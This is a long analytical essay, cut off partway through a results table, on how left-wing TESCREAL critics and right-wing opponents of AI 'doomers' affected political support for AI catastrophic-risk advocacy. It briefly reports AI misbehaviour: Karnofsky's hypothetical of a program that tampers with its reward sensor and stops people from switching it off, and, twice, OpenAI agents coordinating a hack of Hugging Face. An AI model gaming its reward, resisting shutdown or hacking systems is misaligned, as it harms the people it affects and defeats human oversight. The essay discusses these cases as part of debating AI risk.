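# Left-wing TESCREAL critiques and right-wing attacks on AI "doomers": how far they converged and what it did to AI safety's political support

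## Who is arguing with whom?

Since 2023, critics on the left and the right have attacked people who warn that advanced AI could kill on a mass scale or escape human control. On the left, researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems argue that talk of extinction flatters the companies selling the technology and hides what they are doing now. Two of these critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, trace this talk to a group of ideologies they named TESCREAL, an acronym whose last three letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism. On the right, investors and officials who want American AI built quickly call the people giving these warnings "doomers", a hostile label for anyone who takes an AI catastrophe seriously, and dismiss the warnings as a well-funded scare meant to bring in regulation.

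The left-wing and right-wing critics want very different things from government, and mostly dislike each other. But Democrats are the main audience for the left-wing critics, and the Trump administration for the right-wing ones, so together they could have left the people who warn of AI catastrophe without allies in either party.

### The four groups

Catastrophic-risk advocates want policy to guard against AI causing mass death, loss of human control or extinction. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described two main routes to disaster. Someone, such as a dictator or terrorist, might misuse AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. Or engineers who meant no harm might give a system a goal that wasn't quite what they intended, and the system might become very good at pursuing it. His example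 was a program that learns by collecting points, as in a video game. Outside the game, a clever enough version could do best by tampering with the sensor that counts the points and preventing people from switching the program off. Karnofsky thought such an accident unlikely overall and did not think the danger applied to the systems of 2016, but he took the risk seriously because the stakes were so large.

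The advocates' best-known organisations are the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, and the Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks. Their best-known scientists are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The advocates disagree on how far government should go. Some would settle for audits, liability and a competent regulator. Others want to forbid anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at intellectual work, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

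AI ethics scholars study what AI already does to people. In a 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender gave a representative list: wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that makes routine wage theft easier. They asked policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research into such harms and to distrust reports from corporate labs. Hanna works at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Margaret Mitchell, another prominent scholar in the field, went from Google to the AI company Hugging Face.

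Hanna and Bender also compared language models to giant Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers, and denied that the models could reason at all. That claim has held up much less well than their list of harms. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentioned a multi-day hack of Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had coordinated among themselves, which a toy that gives stock answers could not do. A reader can still accept the ethics scholars' account of present harms, including wrongful arrests, while rejecting their account of what the models can do.

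The tech right and the populist right both belong to the Trump coalition, but they disagree about AI. The tech right consists of investors and founders who favour fast AI development, and its most prominent spokesmen are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. They fear that regulation will hand the lead to China, and they want Washington to impose little or none. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the administration also feared a slowdown could sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted.

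The populist right consists of nationalists and religious conservatives who distrust AI and often the men who sell it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri are its loudest voices on the subject. Populists worry about jobs, children confiding in chatbots, the power of technology companies and, among the more religious, engineers who hope to improve on the human being. They will accept much more government action than the tech right will, which makes them possible partners for people trying to reduce catastrophic risk. The two wings share some people. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay on the mood of Silicon Valley, describes how one faction of disillusioned technologists joined the New Right, where they and the investor Peter Thiel backed J. D. Vance for the Senate in 2022.

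### Effective altruism, longtermism and accelerationism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good. Forlini dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. The movement grew until 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ruined the reputation of EA's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. In a 2024 survey, about 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, so EA's left-wing critics are mostly attacking others on the left.

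Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as present ones and could vastly outnumber them, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is very valuable. Effective altruists are split on this view. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists, because anyone who expects dangerous systems within twenty years, as Karnofsky thought possible, has reason to fear for people alive today.

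EA money reached AI safety through a method for ranking causes. Open Philanthropy scored each cause on importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether extra work would help). Karnofsky judged AI risk important because he saw a 10% or greater chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. He judged it neglected because he found only a few organisations working on the risks, most of them with ties to EA, and one other large private funder, Elon Musk. His main doubt had been tractability, but conversations with researchers convinced him that some of the technical problems were ready to be worked on.

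In the same post, Karnofsky gave a lower ranking to the harm that automation might do to workers and to equality. He thought this harm would probably come gradually, would do less damage in the worst case, and already had more people working on it. An AI ethics scholar would have ranked these priorities in nearly the reverse order. Much of the later quarrel was already present in 2016 as a disagreement about priorities, though the two sides had hardly begun to argue. Karnofsky also foresaw that successfully publicizing the risks could lead to crude media coverage and then to bad regulation.

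Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites the grant as an example of EA's reach into the industry. The funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Its giving to all causes in 2025 came to just over $1 billion, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), so AI safety received about a third.

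EA's leaders often say in the movement's defence that global health and development received much more EA money than AI for many years. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said so in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). That is probably right about the past, but it may not stay right for long now that one funder is putting a billion dollars a year into AI safety, even though Coefficient Giving is raising its global health spending too.

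There are personal ties as well as financial ones. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to eNCA, her brother Dario, the chief executive, moved in EA circles in the movement's early days but now keeps his distance. Neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist, according to Scribner. Critics on both the left and the right cite connections of this kind, which are real but do not by themselves establish anyone's motives.

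Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little or no regulation. Some go by "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a name coined to mock EA. A pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* later identified as Guillaume Verdon, launched the label in May 2022. Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, took it up. The New Atlantis reported that e/acc's founders did not object to work on making AI reliable, only to letting fear guide it, and that followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal poll. So accelerationism and the tech right overlap but are not the same. Gebru called the e/acc crowd "absolutely bonkers", an early sign that EA's critics on the left would not side with its opponents in Silicon Valley.

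### How the quarrel became public in 2023

In the last week of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research, but these demands got less attention. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general. More than 1,000 people signed at the outset, including Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and more than 31,000 eventually did.

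The letter's signatories asked about propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and losing control of civilisation. The letter does not use the word "extinction". The labs responded mildly, and none paused. An Anthropic spokesman told Fortune (2023) that it was helpful for people to be debating approaches to safety.

The ethics scholars responded sharply. The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell had argued that large language models string words together by probability without grasping their meaning. The letter used the paper to support a sentence about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", a description the four scholars thought false. On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a reply objecting that the letter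 ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, highlighted the reply's most far-reaching line, which called the hypothetical risks the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism".

The two sides agreed more than their tone suggested. The four authors endorsed some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, and said they had made them first. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants at surveilled borders and the contractors who screen a model's worst output. Both documents favored regulating AI. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI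 pause that cited their research* asked Tegmark's institute whether it was ignoring present harms, and the institute pointed to a passage affirming that discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power were real. Mitchell was unmoved, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (Goudarzi, 2023). Hinton and Bengio led the list on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed closely by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, also signed. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers noted that Meta's leaders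 had not signed and said that the harms people were already feeling also needed attention.

Unlike the pause letter, this statement made no demands, so a chief executive could sign it without giving anything up. Its brevity explains both its reach and the suspicion it drew. Hanna and Bender saw the industry's signatures as a manoeuvre to turn regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Others in technology complained of regulatory capture, where a firm shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance to keep competitors out. Both complaints soon drew on the same list of signatories.

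### Three meanings of "convergence"

People who say that left and right "converged" against the doomers may mean that both reached the same conclusion, that one borrowed from the other, or that the two acted together. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to mistake a shared conclusion, the weakest claim, for joint action, the strongest.

Two critics can attack the same target for different reasons, so showing that they agree requires comparing their arguments. In October 2026, two magazines published attacks on effective altruism (EA) within three weeks of each other. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-wing *New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified their hoarding of wealth. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative *Stanford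 Review*, Wang (2026) accused EA's network of engineering public support for a government-enforced slowdown. The articles have little in common beyond their target. The first treats EA as an excuse for oligarchs, and the second treats it as a plot to restrain their companies.

Borrowing means that one side took an argument, a phrase or a piece of research from the other. Resemblance doesn't prove borrowing, because both sides knew about the FTX scandal and the chief executives' signatures and could have drawn similar conclusions independently. Better evidence would be a citation, an unusual term that the right used after left-wing scholars coined it, or a writer's own account of where an idea came from.

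Two groups can help defeat the same bill without communicating. Acting together requires contact, such as joint letters, shared funders, meetings or a common lobbying plan.

Whether the critics damaged political support for catastrophic-risk advocates is a separate question. They could have driven away the advocates' allies in both parties without ever meeting or reading each other, and working closely together would not have guaranteed that result. The evidence is in which politicians sponsored the advocates' bills, which voted for them, and which stopped returning the advocates' calls. Lieu's signature shows that at least one Democrat was willing to be publicly associated with the advocates in May 2023.

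## What does the TESCREAL critique say, and does it hold up?

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym in 2023, while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the news site Truthdig. By June it had appeared in the *Financial Times* and Business Insider. They made their full case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The paper tried to explain why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. They argued that seven related ideologies with roots in eugenics had made AGI look like the obvious goal.

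According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in the AGI movement had written, drew on journalists' investigations of projects and money, and used existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Torres had also once held some of the views they criticized. In an interview with Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled discovering transhumanism in the mid-2000s, publishing a critique of it and then accepting it, largely because the technologies seemed inevitable. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), writes that Torres was later a longtermist philosopher before deciding that longtermism was deeply harmful.

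### The seven letters

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the blog LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. The table draws mainly on Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a guide to the paper for general readers.

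| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings | Some people the critics name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People can and should use technology to transcend the limits of human bodies and minds | The word spread from 1957, the movement from the late 1980s | Bostrom, David Pearce, Max More |
| Extropianism | A libertarian transhumanism: intelligence and order should expand without limit, guided by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 | More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
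| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring change too fast to comprehend | The word dates from 1991 | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (modern) | Our posthuman descendants, some of them digital, should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | A community that trains itself to reason better, many of whose members decided that AI mattered most | LessWrong, 2009 | Yudkowsky, Tallinn, Thiel |
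| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do the most good | 2009 to 2011 | MacAskill, Ord, Bankman-Fried |
| Longtermism | Protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority | Oxford, late 2010s | Bostrom, MacAskill, Musk |

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and the next three ideologies variations on it, so the first four letters describe one family of beliefs. The last three fit less well, since a person can give to malaria charities or try to reason better without wanting to become posthuman. Even sympathetic readers tend to find cosmism a stretch. Brennan treats it as a near-synonym of extropianism, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked in 2024, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them."

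### The argument

Gebru and Torres start with an engineering argument, that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety. The term has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who edited the first book on AGI, had in mind a program with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. An engineer can test a braking system against requirements because they know what it is for and in what conditions it must work. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can write such requirements for a system meant to do anything at all. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems and more.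 Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

Gebru and Torres then ask why anyone would want to build a machine they cannot test. They answer that people in the bundle expect AGI to deliver a utopia and so treat building it as a mission. They trace that hope back through transhumanism to the eugenics movement in Britain and America, and they find the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice still widespread among people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They add that the language of "safety" protects the builders, because a company trying to make AGI can call itself an AI safety organisation while selling unsafe products. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, such as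 detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language.

That conclusion follows from the engineering argument alone, because anyone who thinks undefined systems are untestable has a reason to prefer narrow ones, regardless of any link to Victorian eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also complains that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is. It treats the motives of those pursuing AGI as a further dispute, and cites Gebru and Torres there. The complaint about accountability can also be made without the eugenics argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military push for AI leaves technologists to decide how much risk is tolerable, when governments and legislatures should decide.

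The engineering argument is the soundest part of the critique, though it proves less than Gebru and Torres want. Testers cannot show that a general system is safe in every use, but they can check whether it will help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, and a company can restrict what it sells the system for. Galactica is also a poor guide to what general systems can do now. But testing gets harder as systems become more capable. OpenAI's agents, for example, coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, which nobody is likely to have written into a specification.

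### The historical claim: descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres regard the modern transhumanist movement as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals would choose the improvements that states had once tried to impose. The evidence for this is historical and begins with Francis Galton, who argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that several generations of well-chosen marriages could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to prevent others from doing so. California sterilised people by force from 1909 to 1979. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" for the idea that humanity could transcend itself, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society.

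There is fairly good evidence for the link from transhumanism to AGI. Goertzel, who later wrote the cosmist manifesto, said his aim was "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book.

Other parts of the history fit less well. The proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field dates from 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, and already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought, so computer scientists wanted such machines before there was a transhumanist movement to inspire them. The philosopher Seth Lazar has made a similar complaint, calling the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and saying that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses the tone but not the missing strands.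 In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres widens the ancestry a little, dating the movement to the early 1990s and tracing its roots to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as eugenics.

### The sociological claim: shared people and money

Gebru and Torres document who belonged to the TESCREAL movements and who funded them. Bostrom appears under four of the seven ideologies and Yudkowsky under three. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute. In 2010, Demis Hassabis approached Thiel after the Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in superintelligence, and secured money for DeepMind, which Musk and Tallinn also backed. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at its founding in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from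 Bankman-Fried's companies. Its investors also included Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy.

The paper's strongest evidence is that some of the people most afraid of AGI helped pay for the first serious attempts to build it. When DeepMind started, "general intelligence" was an unpopular subject among researchers, and the beliefs of a few rich men largely explain why anyone backed the company.

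They explain less about what came later. In the 2023 Truthdig article, Torres conceded that the profit motive drives Microsoft and Google, but said that profit was "only part of the picture" and that the bundle was just as integral. That is fair for 2010, but the wish to make money is enough to explain Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which reached a reported $10 billion in 2023, after the company had seen a chatbot gain 100 million users in two months. Some of the links are also weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

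Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not share these ideologies and may not know how close they are to people who do. Gebru was less careful in May 2023, when she tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people like Bostrom. A computer scientist can cite Bostrom on the risks of AI without wanting to upload his mind or settle other galaxies. If a citation is enough for membership, the label applies to anyone persuaded by one of these people's arguments, not just to a network of friends and funders.

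### The moral claim: old prejudices and future people

The moral claim has two parts. The first is that the eugenicists' attitudes survive. Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. They point out that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than more intelligent people. They also point out that people in these circles have supported the work of Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist.

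Their most telling example is PELTIV, or "potential expected long-term instrumental value", a score for people that the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate lost points for having an ordinary IQ of 100. People working on poverty or climate scored low and people working on AI scored highest. The score is stronger evidence than an unpleasant email from 1996, which may reveal only what its writer thought, because an organisation designed it.

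Gebru and Torres describe harmful AI systems as a result of these prejudiced attitudes, but evidence that the attitudes exist does not establish that they cause the harm. A hiring program trained on a firm's past decisions will repeat the firm's past discrimination even if nobody involved has encountered eugenic ideas.

The other part of the critique concerns longtermism. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If their lives count as much as ours, reducing extinction risk by one part in 10¹⁸ would save 10⁴⁰ lives on average, compared with the roughly 8 × 10⁹ people alive now. Torres argues that, for longtermists, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would therefore be the trillions of people never born, and the deaths of everyone alive would come second. Torres also finds it hard to see what longtermists could rule out doing to prevent such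 a catastrophe.

### What one label can explain about Andreessen and Yudkowsky

The critique groups accelerationists and "doomers" together. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres as calling the futures that effective altruists and effective accelerationists imagine "more or less identical". Andreessen is therefore as much a target as Yudkowsky. For a while, Andreessen described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

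Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things from government. Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. He wants research to stop indefinitely, and he would support a treaty that allowed military strikes on countries that continued it. Andreessen believes that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it are responsible for the resulting deaths.

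Brennan is hostile to the acronym but grants that they have a good deal in common. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from us should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing but would look similar to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and free speech.

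Those shared assumptions explain why both men think AI is worth fighting about, but not why one would shut the data centres and the other would build more. Most of that difference comes from a factual disagreement about whether people can control a superintelligence. Some of it may come from money, since Andreessen invests in technology companies. A senator who hears that a witness is a TESCREAList learns that the witness expects AI to transform the world, but not whether the witness would support a ban.

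Torres's reference entry sums up the movement's view as a demand that humanity build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. That is a recognisable description of OpenAI or Anthropic, but a bad one of Yudkowsky, who wants them to stop building AGI.

The TESCREAL label is more useful to someone who objects to a posthuman future. Torres's view is roughly that a universe full of posthumans would be a disaster, so Andreessen and Yudkowsky are only disagreeing about how fast to pursue something nobody should pursue. But legislators vote on audits, liability and limits on training rather than on the far future, and Andreessen and Yudkowsky are on opposite sides of those issues. A critic who groups them together loses sight of who would support regulation.

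### Brennan's objection: several movements, and thought experiments mistaken for plans

Brennan wrote in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and mostly criticized Torres, who has written far more about the subject than Gebru. Brennan's first complaint is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. The paper's own caveat partly answers this objection, but the tweet about Bengio shows why Brennan thought it was necessary.

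Brennan's second complaint is about thought experiments. Torres attacks Bostrom for arguing that tiny reductions in extinction risk can outweigh the deaths of many living people, and Yudkowsky for preferring the torture of one person to an unimaginable number of people getting specks of dust in their eyes. Brennan answers that moral philosophers argue about repugnant cases all the time to find out where their principles break down, and that hardly anyone intends to act on them. Philosophers in these circles mostly regard the argument from tiny probabilities as a paradox to be solved. Effective altruists have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion.

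This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists are planning atrocities, but a weaker answer to the charge that their ideas are dangerous. Brennan admits that effective altruists are unusual among people who discuss ethics because they act on some of their conclusions, and that nobody has a principled account of when to stop following an argument. As Brennan says, other effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, but they did so only after it had happened.

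Brennan's most persuasive point is that Torres and the longtermists disagree more about the facts of AI than about ethics. Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at about one in a thousand, so a consistent longtermist who thought AI harmless would worry a great deal about the climate. Longtermists put AI first because they think it could kill everyone within decades. Evidence about Bostrom's ethics can't settle what a superintelligence would do.

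Brennan goes too far at the end by concluding that the critique rests on a complete rejection of technological progress. Some of Torres's essays can be read that way, but in their paper Gebru and Torres ask engineers to build translation tools and crop-disease detectors. Brennan also says little about the funding record, the part of the critique that a defender of effective altruism would find hardest to explain away.

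### Hughes and Sennesh's objection from the left

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh are left-wing futurists. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (June 2023), they accused Gebru and Torres of presenting unlike ideas as a single toxic bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley elite. They shared some of the criticisms of that elite, but argued that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore and some tenets that contradict those of the others.

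Calling the critique a conspiracy theory is too strong. A conspiracy theory needs secret coordination, and Gebru and Torres rely mainly on published investments, signed articles and open memberships. Bostrom, for example, publicly links transhumanism with longtermism, since he helped found a transhumanist association and supplied much of the theory for longtermism. The accusation does point to a weakness in how the theory handles evidence, though. If both people racing to build AGI and people trying to forbid it confirm the theory, it is difficult to say what would count against it.

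Their other complaint is that the left is giving up on the future, which Hughes had been trying to prevent for years. *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a blog post mocking him, quotes his description of "technoprogressives" who favour a guaranteed basic income and trace the idea to Condorcet, Thomas Paine and the socialist tradition. He argued that automation could free people from labour, but that only collective action would ensure that it did. He and Sennesh were still making the case on *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), a Bungacast podcast episode about the TESCREAL acronym and alternatives to "bourgeois futurism".

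Gebru and Torres could answer that well-designed tools serving the communities that use them are a left-wing vision of technology. That is true, but the vision is limited because it doesn't cover whether socialists should want longer lives or the end of work. Hughes and Sennesh want the left to take up these questions before the billionaires answer them.

### Does the ancestry of an idea matter?

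To reject a belief because of its origins is to commit the genetic fallacy. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination, and nobody thinks his eugenics discredits their research. Likewise, Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

Genealogies are also easy to produce. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own talk of millenarian cults to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian beliefs about the end times. Even if that genealogy is right, Gebru and Torres may still be correct about AGI.

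Gebru and Torres have a reply, because their case rests on more than ancestry. They claim that the old attitudes persist, and they offer PELTIV and "dysgenic pressures" as present-day evidence. Readers can use the history in this way to decide where to look for prejudice, and finding it would matter when deciding whom to trust with a powerful technology. It is a fallacy, however, to treat the ancestry as a reason to dismiss the warnings themselves.

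### What Torres thinks about building superintelligence

Torres takes the dangers of advanced technology seriously. In passages that Brennan quotes, Torres wrote that at the current rate of development a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and that technology is much more likely to cause our extinction than to save us from it. Torres proposed slowing innovation or halting it completely. Brennan also reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

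On policy, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen or the AI companies, but the two want a halt for different reasons. Yudkowsky objects to building AGI with our current understanding and still hopes that our descendants will reach the stars, whereas Torres does not want a posthuman future even if it could be reached safely.

Torres's position is also difficult to reconcile with the paper's complaint that talk of apocalypse helps companies evade accountability. A warning can be true and still benefit the person giving it, as may be the case when an AI company's chief executive warns of extinction. It is much harder to see how a company benefits when Yudkowsky demands that it stop work.

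Enforcement is a problem for both Torres and Yudkowsky. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that could lead to strikes on a nuclear-armed country. Brennan asks how any government could enforce Torres's moratorium without threatening military action. That is a fair question, since anyone who wants a permanent ban has to say what should happen to a country that ignores it.

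## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics can argue, without raising the history of eugenics, that warnings of extinction take attention, money or regulation away from the harms AI is doing now. This claim is more widely held than the TESCREAL critique. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* urged readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee in Britain also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Gebru was still making the distraction claim in September 2026.

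"Distraction" can mean at least four things: the public might worry less about present harms, funders and researchers might neglect them, lawmakers might neglect them, or companies might use the warnings to advertise their products' power while escaping blame for what the products do. These claims need different evidence, and some have much better support than others.

### The critics' case

*The AI Con* (2025), a book by Bender and Hanna, opens in the US Senate, where in late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked guests at the eighth of his nine AI forums for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI disaster such as human extinction. Hanna said on KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that this was the wrong question, because people were already suffering from deepfake pornography, automated targeting in Gaza and software that judges students' exams. Powerful people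 have limited time, and Schumer was using some of his to discuss a hypothetical. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), Bender, Hanna and Muldowney complained that policymakers "who should know better" were falling for a story that suits Big Tech.

Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, said in a Slate interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She objected on moral grounds to calling a risk "existential" only when it also reaches the most privileged person in the world, because that means the danger to everyone else doesn't count until then. She called this another way of "sitting on our hands while these harms play out".

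Whittaker asks why the threats low-wage workers already face were never treated as an emergency. An advocate could reply that extinction would kill these workers too, which is true but doesn't answer her question. Her objection would stand even if talk of extinction had drawn no money or attention away from present harms, so the evidence below can't refute it.

The argument about advertising owes a lot to Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, who coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. A critic who says an app controls its users' minds, for example, endorses the company's sales pitch to advertisers. Bender applied the same reasoning to AI on KQED, arguing that someone who says a system is so powerful that it will kill everyone is still saying it is very powerful. In *The AI Con*, she and Hanna call doomers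 and boosters two sides of one coin because both believe that autonomous and powerful AI is inevitable.

### Do people who read about extinction worry less about present harms?

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

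In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate dangers, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

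The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
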